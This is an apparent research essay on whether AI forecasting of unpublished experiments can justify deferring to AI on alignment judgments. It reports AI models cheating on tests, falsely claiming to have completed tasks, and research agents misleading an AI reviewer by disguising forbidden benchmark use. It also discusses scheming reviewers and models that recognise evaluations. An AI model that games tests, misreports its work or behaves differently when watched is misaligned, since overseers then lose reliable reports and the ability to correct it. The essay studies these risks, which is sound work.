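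Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small models themselves. In half of them, a change to the code froze part of the model after the first 20% of training, so forecasters couldn't see its effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both predicted which model would end with the lower error in all 36 pairs that differed only in this change. Choosing whichever model was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. Every pair tested the same change under different settings and random seeds, so a forecaster who correctly guessed that freezing part of a model would hurt it could have answered all 36. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of the damage is better evidence than the perfect score. The model predicted that error would increase by 0.098, and the researchers measured an increase of 0.116.

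Adding results from three related past experiments to the prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%, whereas letting models run code and search the literature helped little. According to Bansal and colleagues, *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) also found that records of past experiments improve predictions. Laboratories should therefore test a model with their archive of past experiments, which is closer to how staff would use it, and without the archive, to see how the model might do on research with no precedents.

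### These studies tell us little about confidence

The two studies of paired ideas asked models only to choose one idea from each pair. Bansal and colleagues asked for a single number, with no probability or range. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) prompts a model for the median gain it expects from an experiment and specifies that this is not a confidence score. Zhao and colleagues asked for low, middle and high forecasts, but their main comparison scores only the middle one. So we know roughly how accurate current models are at these tasks, but not whether a researcher could tell the models' good predictions from their bad ones.

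A tester could easily collect this information by repeating the Kaggle study and asking each model for a range with an 80% chance of containing the new score. If the model is calibrated, about 80% of the scores will fall inside its ranges, and 269 ideas would be enough to measure that share to within about five percentage points. The ranges should also be wider for ideas where the model's central estimate turns out to be far off.

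When a model compares two ideas, swapping their order gives a crude measure of its confidence. If its answer changes, a user can ignore that prediction without knowing the outcome. Counting such answers as ordinary errors hides this. Reporting how often the model was consistent, and how often its consistent answers were right, would be more informative.

### Predictions of alignment findings

In 2025, researchers reported that language models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code, began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The models encouraged users to harm themselves, for instance, or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about follow-up work, reports that the original researchers surveyed experts before publishing and that the experts found the result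 highly unexpected.

Asking experts before publication was valuable, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. But a rating of surprise can't be scored as a forecast, because it doesn't show whether the experts would have given the result a 1% chance or a 20% chance. We also can't judge their foresight from a single finding, especially one that the researchers may have chosen to ask about because it surprised them. A better survey would mix several unpublished results with plausible false ones and ask for the probability that each is true. The organisers could then check whether experts gave higher probabilities to the true results, and run the same test on AI models. The list could no longer include emergent misalignment, since most current models have probably read about it.

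*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) is mainly about whether reviewers can detect deliberately corrupted research, but it also includes a small test of how well current models predict the results of new safety experiments. The test used six honest experiments. One examined whether a model can learn to predict the effects of fine-tuning, and another examined how a model's behaviour changes when a prompt gives it the identity of a different model. Before each experiment, three or four researchers, including the one who would run it, predicted the answers to its main questions. Ten AI models read the same plans and made predictions five times each.

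The researchers' answers were fully correct 40% of the time and partly correct 28%. With half credit for partly correct answers, they scored 53.6%, and the models scored between 48.0% and 61.2%. The best models may therefore be about as good as the researchers, but six experiments are far too few to say which are better. The researchers' scores also varied widely. On one experiment, four of them scored between 31.5% and 80.5%, so a model compared with a single expert could have looked much better or much worse than the expert, depending on which one was chosen.

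These scores call for some caution, partly because Claude Fable 5.1, one of the forecasters, also graded most of the answers. When one of the study's authors graded a sample of the human predictions, the two graders agreed 78% of the time, and the AI was usually more generous when they disagreed. Nobody checked the grading of the AI predictions this way. The study also gives no score for simple guessing, although many questions had yes-or-no answers or only a few likely ones. It asked for definite answers rather than probabilities, so it can't show whether the models were more confident when they were right.

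### How a laboratory could use its own held-back experiments

No laboratory appears to have published a larger test of this kind, with probabilities, repeated runs and a complete set of its own alignment experiments. The procedure would be simple but would require some discipline. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether training a model to give shorter answers makes it less likely to mention its own mistakes, which it currently does 60% of the time.

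Each experiment should be on the test list before anyone runs it. At the start of each quarter, someone outside the research teams could record every alignment experiment the teams plan and give each a number that stays on the list whatever happens, so that null results remain in the test. The list also needs a rule for broken experiments, such as allowing two attempts to fix a crash before recording the question as void. Teams can add experiments during the quarter if they register them before starting.

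Next, the team writes down how it will measure the outcome. This matters particularly in alignment research because small choices can change the result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the usual measure of emergent misalignment depends on which model judges the answers, how bad an answer must be to count, and which questions the researchers ask. The team should therefore fix the judging model's version, the test questions and the scoring threshold in advance, and save the analysis code. There is some precedent for this in the original emergent misalignment work, whose evaluation files include 48 questions labelled as preregistered, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026).

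Even a fixed analysis can give a misleading answer if the experiment is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an initial experiment in which a few good examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment, but it traces most of this effect to differences in response length in the training data. After the researchers corrected for length, the models could become misaligned again. A forecaster who predicted an easy reversal would have been right about the first experiment and wrong about the corrected one. The laboratory can't anticipate every such problem, but it can ask a second team to review the design before anyone makes a prediction.

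Researchers should also train several copies of the model with different random seeds. If one copy mentions its mistakes 52% of the time and another 61%, a single run could show either a clear fall from 60% or almost no change. The AI could instead be asked to predict the average of five copies. The spread between them would also show how accurately anyone could have predicted the result.

Forecasters then give a probability to each of three outcomes: the rate falls by more than five percentage points, rises by more than five, or stays within five. Listing "little change" as a separate outcome makes forecasters take null results seriously. They should also give a central estimate and an 80% range for the new rate. The AI and several researchers from other teams answer from the same written plan. The experiment's designer should also answer, but the laboratory should report that forecast separately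 because the designer knows more than the plan contains.

Someone outside the project should store the predictions before training begins. The laboratory can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone edited a prediction later. The researchers running the experiment shouldn't see the predictions until they have recorded the result.

When an AI company tests its own models, its internal reports, code and chat logs may contain the results, and it may train later models on some of this material. If AI agents run the experiments, their records will also contain the results. The company should keep all of this out of training data for as long as it wants to reuse the questions, and record which models had access to which material. An outside organisation could hold the results instead, which would also make the test more convincing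 to people outside the company.

For questions with three outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors of all three probabilities. If the AI gives 70% to little change, 20% to a fall and 10% to a rise, and the rate barely changes, its score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If the rate falls, its score is 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14. Suppose 60% of rates in the laboratory's past experiments barely changed, 30% fell and 10% rose. Somebody who always gave those probabilities would score about 0.54 on average, and the AI has to score lower than this to be of any use. These scores aren't comparable with Brier scores for yes-or-no questions.

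The laboratory should then publish the result of every question on the list. If it has to keep a result secret, it should still publish the AI's score on that question and the reason for the secrecy. Suppose it ran 60 experiments and the outcome the AI rated most likely was correct in 33 of them, or 55%. If the team later excluded 12 experiments as too unclear to count, and the AI had been right about only three of those, its accuracy would rise to 63% (30 of 48). The team might have had honest reasons for each exclusion, but readers need both figures. They also need to know how many questions were excluded and whether the AI's confidence was different on those.

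It would be especially useful for alignment if the laboratory also reported separately how well the AI predicted the experiments where the researchers' average forecast favoured the wrong outcome. Emergent misalignment would presumably have been one of these. Agreeing with researchers when they are right adds little to what they already know, but an AI that often predicted the results they got wrong could help them choose which experiments to run first. There may be only about 20 such results in 200 experiments, so the laboratory would have to collect them over several years, or pool them with other laboratories, to measure this well.

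## How close these tests come to the judgments alignment deference needs

Testing an AI on a laboratory's unpublished experiments measures how well the AI predicts experimental results. But most of the decisions the laboratory might want to hand over to the AI aren't predictions about a planned experiment with a short list of outcomes. A good score is therefore much stronger evidence of the AI's judgment on some of these decisions than on others.

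### Five judgments people might hand over

Alignment researchers often have to judge whether a training change removed a bad behaviour or only hid it. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant to stop claiming that it ran checks it never ran, and the rate of false claims falls from 12% to 1% in the company's evaluation. The assistant may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the evaluation and behave well only there. A commenter on Clymer's essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* considers this ambiguity the central difficulty of alignment, because developers who train against a warning sign mostly can't tell whether they fixed the problem or only removed the sign.

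They also have to judge whether a body of evidence supports a safety claim. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is scheming, and the model then passes three audits. A harmless model would always pass, and each audit would miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If the audits fail independently, a scheming model would pass all three only 0.8% of the time, and the chance that this one is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If a scheming model that passes one audit would pass them all, perhaps because it would recognise each as a test, the chance falls only to about 2%. The audit results are the same in both cases, so the safety claim depends on a judgment about how the audits are related. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a mistake in this step can make a safety assessment catastrophically wrong even if every piece of evidence is right.

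A research director might have to decide whether to spend two years of funding on better monitoring of AI agents or on better internal readouts. If she chooses monitoring, she will never find out what the work on readouts would have produced.

Someone also has to ask whether the company has missed a failure mode. For example, its tests may not cover agents that gradually stop following their instructions when left running for weeks, and an AI may wrongly say the list of tests is complete.

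Finally, a safety plan may depend on a conceptual argument. Clymer argues that people could hand AI development to an AI that builds a slightly more capable successor, which builds another, in steps small enough for each generation to repair the flaws that appear in the next. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a gentle push but leaves the bowl after a hard one. An AI assessing the plan would have to judge whether real systems behave this way, which Clymer says he doesn't know.

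### How these judgments differ from test questions

| Judgment | Does an answer arrive, and when? | Similar past cases | Who frames the question? | Cost of error | Could the model gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | Yes, at once or after the experiment | Many | The tester | Usually small | Rarely |
| Was the behaviour removed or hidden? | Sometimes, if a new test or real use exposes it | Some, mostly in weaker models | The developer who chooses the measure | Large if the company releases the model | Yes, if it wants the behaviour to survive |
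| Does the evidence support the safety claim? | Perhaps only after release | Few with known outcomes | Whoever assembles the evidence, possibly an AI | Possibly catastrophic | Yes, if it wants the new model released |
| Which research deserves effort? | After months or years, and only for the work chosen | Some, in different circumstances | Research leaders, possibly with AI advice | Wasted years | Yes, by steering work away from methods that would constrain it |
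| Has a failure mode been missed? | Only if someone finds it or it happens | Few, and probably unlike the new one | The AI itself | Possibly catastrophic | Yes, by keeping quiet |
| Does the conceptual argument hold? | Often never | Few with agreed answers | The argument's author | Depends on the plan | Yes, if the conclusion affects how people control AI |

The biggest difference is probably that judgments about alignment may have no known answers to check them against. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that developers can eventually measure progress in AI capabilities by something objective, such as revenue, but may have only fallible human judgment to measure progress in alignment. Carlsmith expects empirical alignment research to be easier to evaluate than conceptual research, and hopes that automating the empirical part will help with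 the conceptual part.

The hard part of discovering emergent misalignment was thinking to check whether training a model on insecure code would make it hostile in unrelated conversations. A tester who asks a forecaster that question has already done that part. The forecaster could therefore answer such questions well and still never think of one itself.

### The argument for giving the AI's confidence some weight

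A laboratory could still argue from a good score to deference as follows:

1. The model's confidence tracks the truth on unpublished experiments.
2. The same process produces its confidence on alignment questions.
3. Nothing in the move from experiments to alignment questions breaks the link between confidence and truth.
4. So its confidence on alignment questions deserves weight.

The conclusion is modest, since an answer can deserve some weight without settling a decision. Suppose the staff think there is a 60% chance that a training method is safe, and the AI answers 95%. They would adopt the AI's figure if the link held and keep their own if it didn't. If they think there is a 70% chance that the link holds, they should settle on about 85%. This assumes that the AI would be equally likely to answer 95% whether or not the link held, which is reasonable if the link might fail because the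 AI is ignorant, but not if it might fail because the AI is trying to get the method approved.

### Does confidence track truth on unpublished experiments?

Prediction tests measure this directly, and the results so far are mixed. Models' confidence was informative in BrainBench but not in SciPredict, and calibration seems to have worsened when the replicability challenge moved to claims from another project. Most of the machine-learning studies didn't collect probabilities. So the claim may be true of a particular model on a particular kind of experiment, but nobody has shown that it holds for current models in general.

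A model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about unfamiliar experiments. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to each of 200 predictions, and 180 come true, which matches its stated confidence. Of the 200 experiments, 180 were routine, and it got 166 of those right (92%). The other 20 were unlike anything in the literature, and it got only 14 of those right (70%). Questions about the safety of a new kind of AI probably resemble the unfamiliar experiments more than the routine ones.

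A tester can label the unfamiliar experiments in advance and report the model's results on them separately. This would help, but 20 such experiments are too few to measure accuracy well. A laboratory that cares about unfamiliar questions should collect more experiments on them, even if this worsens the model's overall score.

### Does the same process produce both kinds of confidence?

The same network can predict experimental results and make judgments about alignment, but it may do the two tasks in different ways. Small models matched neuroscientists on BrainBench after learning which findings tend to go with which methods. That knowledge is useful when thousands of similar experiments exist, but there is no comparable literature on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

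Training may also have shaped an AI's experimental forecasts and its judgments about AI risk differently. A commenter on Clymer's essay imagines a foundation that runs an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong about AI risk, but whose judges always pick a reassuring essay. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to reassure them. The same AI might still forecast experiments well, because the judges' preferences can't change how an experiment turns out.

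Clymer replies that people can examine how an AI changes its mind. If it responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do, and isn't secretly pursuing other aims, he expects its conclusions after a lot of work to be about as good as those people's. His reply is attractive because people can partly check whether an AI meets these conditions, even though nobody can check whether its opinion is right.

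Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, ran a version of this check in biology. In each test, a model reads a hypothesis, for example that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. It then reads up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time. After each one, it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers hold back the result that settles the hypothesis. All the data come from published sources, so the test measures how well a model weighs evidence, not how well it predicts unpublished results.

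Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were no better than if they had answered 50% every time, mainly because their probabilities were too low. The test contained equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, whereas the original data were unbalanced, so the models' low probabilities might have been more sensible outside the test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

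The researchers also measured whether each piece of evidence moved the models by the right amount. They used the weight of evidence, which is the change in the logarithm of the odds:

weight = log(odds after) − log(odds before)

Suppose a model raises its probability for a hypothesis from 50% to 90%, which moves its odds from 1 to 9. If hypotheses turn out to be true only 75% of the time after such updates, the odds should have risen only to 3. The logarithm of 3 is half the logarithm of 9, so the model moved twice as far as it should have on the log-odds scale. Every model in the study overreacted in this sense. The justified change ranged from 13% of the actual change for an untrained Qwen3 model to 89% for a version the team had trained on known outcomes, with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. An AI that overreacts to evidence might be far too reassured by a single clean audit.

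These findings suggest that Clymer's check is feasible and that current models don't yet pass it, at least in biology. Training helped considerably, and the best trained version reached an AUC of 0.82 and a Brier score of 0.177. A laboratory could train a model similarly on alignment experiments, but only on those whose outcomes the laboratory knows.

### Does anything break the link?

Igoe and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence on whether good judgment carries over to a new subject. They trained a model on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. The model had learned what scale of probabilities to use, but not what makes a hypothesis likely in an unfamiliar area.

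Even the calibration result is less encouraging than it sounds. Half of the hypotheses in every area were true, so a model could stay calibrated by keeping its estimates near 50%, and the researchers acknowledge that this balance may explain the result. Nobody knows what share of proposed alignment methods work or what share of safety claims are true, so an AI judging them couldn't rely on a familiar base rate. Judging whether an AI is scheming is also much further from biology than one area of biology is from another.

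Clymer and Redwood Research are more optimistic about such moves. Clymer thinks it would be rather odd for an AI's behaviour to change wildly when it began the real task, unless it had been faking good behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's essay, assumes that ordinary changes in circumstances are unlikely by themselves to make good behavioural tests highly misleading, but he expects the change from tests to actual deference to be massive.

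A commenter objects to Clymer's view by describing a kind, well-behaved musician who takes charge of an economy and ruins it. The musician wasn't faking kindness, but running an economy requires skills that playing music doesn't reveal. Clymer answers that developers would have to show separately that the AI is as skilled as top human experts. This is fair for tasks where someone can measure skill, but it doesn't help much with conceptual arguments, where experts disagree about which answers are good.

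Developers could instead extend the tests gradually. They might start with forecasts of ordinary machine-learning experiments, then move to alignment experiments that take a day, and later to projects that take months. If the AI's confidence remains informative at each stage, it is more likely to remain so at the next. This approach is sensible, but every test needs an answer to check the forecast against. Even good results on questions that take a year to settle wouldn't show that the AI's confidence remains informative on questions that nobody can settle.

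Greenblatt's best reply is probably that human judgment faces the same problem. Alignment researchers disagree strongly with one another, and they get no more feedback on unanswerable questions than an AI does. By Clymer's standard for deference, an AI only has to do better than the people who would otherwise decide. Clymer also points out that researchers can test an AI's habits of reasoning across many subjects, which is hard to do with people, though he admits that subjects similar enough to the real questions may be hard to find.

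This reply is a strong argument against the view that nobody should ever defer to an AI without feedback. It is a weaker reason to defer to a particular AI, whose errors may be more dangerous than people's even if they are less frequent. Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of one model to make correlated mistakes, since they share training and data. They also expect some of these mistakes to look unlike human ones, so reviewers may not notice them. When a hundred researchers with mediocre judgment disagree, that at least shows a manager that the question is hard, but a hundred copies of one AI may all give the same wrong answer with the same confidence.

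### When the model has a stake in the answer

An AI with a hidden aim would have no reason to lie about whether capuchin monkeys can open a puzzle box, and it would want to answer well because a good score might persuade people to trust it with something important. An honest model and a strategically dishonest one of equal ability would therefore score about the same on neutral science, so a tester couldn't use the score to tell them apart.

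Suppose an honest AI reviewer approves 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 9.5. Now suppose the reviewer has a 50% chance of sharing a dangerous model's hidden aim, perhaps because the company trained both in a similar way. A reviewer that shares the aim always approves the model, so 55% of dangerous models get through, and approval multiplies the odds of safety by only about 1.7. The reviewer could predict neuroscience results equally well in both cases.

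A model can misreport without having a long-term plan. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. These conditions are extreme, and both companies have since released newer models. But the results show that a model may misreport when an honest answer would mean admitting failure. That pressure is mostly absent when a model forecasts somebody else's experiment.

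A laboratory can test for some of this by asking about experiments in which the model appears to have a stake. It could collect 200 private results on whether the model misbehaves in various situations, and 200 similar results for another company's model. If the model predicts misbehaviour in 30% of the other model's cases on average and the true rate is 31%, but predicts 20% for itself when the true rate is 30%, its forecasts are biased in its own favour. With 200 questions in each group, the margin of error on the true rates is about six percentage points, so the ten-point gap is unlikely to be luck. The model might not be lying, since training could have taught it to describe itself favourably, but its answers about its own safety would need correcting either way.

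Finding no gap would be only mildly reassuring, because a patient, scheming AI might answer honestly about 200 small matters and lie only about whether to release its successor.

The best reply to this objection is that developers can rule out scheming separately. Greenblatt assumes they will, and uses behavioural tests to find out whether a non-scheming AI is competent and tries hard. Separating the two questions is reasonable as long as the evidence against scheming doesn't depend on the judgment of the AI being tested, or of another AI that might share its aims. In the research programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps to assess the next, so an early mistake could undermine every later assessment.

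### When the model recognises the test

Clymer calls an AI trustworthy if its behaviour in evaluations represents its behaviour in real use in every respect that matters for safety. A model that can recognise an evaluation may fail this condition even if it behaves well throughout.

Prediction tests are probably easy to recognise, because few working researchers describe an experiment in a paragraph, list four possible outcomes and ask for a probability. A scheming model could use these signs to decide when to be honest. Greenblatt notes that a model with no hidden aims might also behave differently because the test is so obvious. It might consider each outcome carefully in a test but give a quick, agreeable answer to an engineer who asks whether a result looks all right.

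The people or AI agents who build a test can also accidentally reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves an evaluation for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", whose name the model under test can see. They note that models can notice much subtler clues, which a human reviewer might not think to check.

The most practical remedy is to collect forecasts during ordinary work. Whenever researchers ask an AI to help set up an experiment, they could also ask what it expects to happen and record the answer. The laboratory can then compare these forecasts with the model's answers to similar questions in a formal test. If the model is well calibrated in the test but overconfident at work, the laboratory should use the calibration measured at work. This comparison can reveal whether the model behaves differently when tested, but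 it can't reproduce the opportunity a scheming model might be waiting for, because no laboratory will risk a real catastrophe to see what the model does.

### Agents that tried to answer unpublished research questions

Two studies from 2026 gave AI agents whole research projects, which require many of the judgments that prediction tests leave out. In one, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table differ from the data a model was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computer time for experiments.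 The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas resembled the original authors' ideas. The agents failed mainly in judging what their results meant. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It concluded that no detector of the kind could work, which one of the original authors called "proof by example".

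The agents' assessments of their own work are the closest thing in the study to a test of confidence. An AI reviewer read each draft and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It also found many of the flaws the experts later raised. But it mostly rated the papers weak rejects, while the experts considered them clear rejects, and it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

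Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make their papers more convincing. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the data contradicted them. An AI can therefore be honest about its results and still draw badly wrong conclusions from them, so showing that a model isn't scheming would not be enough to justify deferring to it on research.

These are only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The team saw most of the same failures when it repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one system. Newer models may do better. The team's own forecasts also deserve some caution. Twelve members gave a median 30% chance, before seeing any results, that the agents would produce an acceptable paper. But 9 of the 11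 who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

This design would test confidence much better if agents stated, each time they abandoned an approach, the probability that it would work with more effort. The original authors could score some of these probabilities, because they spent months on the same question and know which approaches worked for them. If researchers ran several models through both this exercise and an ordinary prediction test, they could see whether the better forecasters also had better research judgment. The argument for deference currently depends on assuming that they do.

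### Agents that had a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a task with much better feedback. Five agents worked on each of ten alignment failures, such as sycophancy and deception. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a description it couldn't change later, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

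The leading method for each failure did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the best methods also reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. This is fairly good evidence that the training did more than teach the models to pass particular tests. The variety of measures mattered, because when the team had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the gains didn't carry over.

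The contrast with the NeurIPS projects suggests that quick, reliable feedback can make up for poor foresight. The agents could try about 150 ideas and keep the best, so they didn't need to know in advance which would work. Starting from a human researcher's idea made no measurable difference. The agents' own ideas were not very varied, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. People had already made the hardest choices by deciding which ten failures to study and how to measure them.

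The study also provides evidence that agents misreport when they have something to gain. An AI monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plans, for instance by disguising a forbidden use of benchmark material. None of the cheating produced a method that the team reported as the best. The true rate may be higher because the monitor could have missed some cases. The researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

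### Which judgments the tests can inform

Prediction tests are most useful for assessing whether an AI can judge if a training change will last. A laboratory can ask the AI to predict how a newly trained model will behave on a different benchmark, after further training or in a long conversation, and then check the prediction. Good forecasts on a hundred such questions would be strong evidence that the AI can recognise fixes that don't last. They wouldn't show that it can recognise a behaviour that none of the laboratory's tests expose, because the laboratory would score predictions about that behaviour incorrectly.

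The tests partly show how well an AI judges evidence. A tester could adapt the biology study by giving an AI the early evidence about an older model's safety, one item at a time, and comparing its probabilities with what people later discovered. This would show whether the AI overreacts to single findings and whether it treats related audits as independent. But such cases are scarce, and they come from models too weak to hide much. The adapted test also would not cover the final step, which is using all the evidence to estimate the probability that a much more capable model is scheming.

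Choosing between lines of research is also partly testable. Forecasts of single experiments help when a project consists of many short ones, and Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to decide which long, expensive experiments are worth running. But good probabilities don't guarantee good choices. When Igoe and colleagues asked their trained model directly which experiment to run next, it chose no better than other models. Its choices were much better when they used its probabilities to calculate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty. In that setting, the first experiment chosen by calculation yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best first choice by a model asked directly. A laboratory should therefore ask the model for forecasts and use them to compare the experiments itself. For a two-year research programme, the calculation would need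 probabilities for outcomes that nobody can list in advance.

Ordinary prediction tests give very little evidence about whether an AI would notice a missing failure mode. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues propose a better test, in which a forecaster sees what researchers knew about one generation of models and predicts which new or rare failures will appear in the next. This would measure how many of those failures an AI can anticipate, but it couldn't support the claim that nothing is missing, because the answer key would contain only the failures that somebody eventually found.

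These tests barely measure how well an AI judges conceptual arguments, though some arguments have a step that an experiment can test. For Clymer's ball in a bowl, researchers could put a small flaw into a weak model, have it train a successor, and see whether the flaw shrinks or grows over several generations. An AI that predicted the result correctly would deserve some credit on that step. But its forecasting record would be almost no evidence about whether the same thing would happen with systems far more capable than any that exist.

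### What a failed test would show

A failed test can be more informative than a passed one. If a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy on experiments with clear questions and plenty of precedent, its confidence is unlikely to be reliable on vaguer questions with no precedent. A laboratory that was relying on test scores to justify deferring to the model would then need some other reason to trust it.

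The tester should first rule out less interesting explanations for a poor score. The rating scale may have obscured information that the model had, as perhaps in SciPredict, or the outcomes may have been too noisy for anyone to predict. The model may also have lacked knowledge of that field. Since the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones didn't carry over between areas of biology, a poor score in chemistry is only weak evidence about alignment experiments. A model might also do badly on purpose if it expected a high score to lead to tighter controls.

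The way the model failed also matters. If its probabilities are consistently too high, researchers can use past outcomes to correct its forecasts for next month's experiments. They can't do this for a safety judgment that nobody can check, because there are no past outcomes to use. A steady bias that would be a nuisance in everyday research is therefore a serious problem for deference.

A model that fails the test can still help with alignment research whose results people can check.
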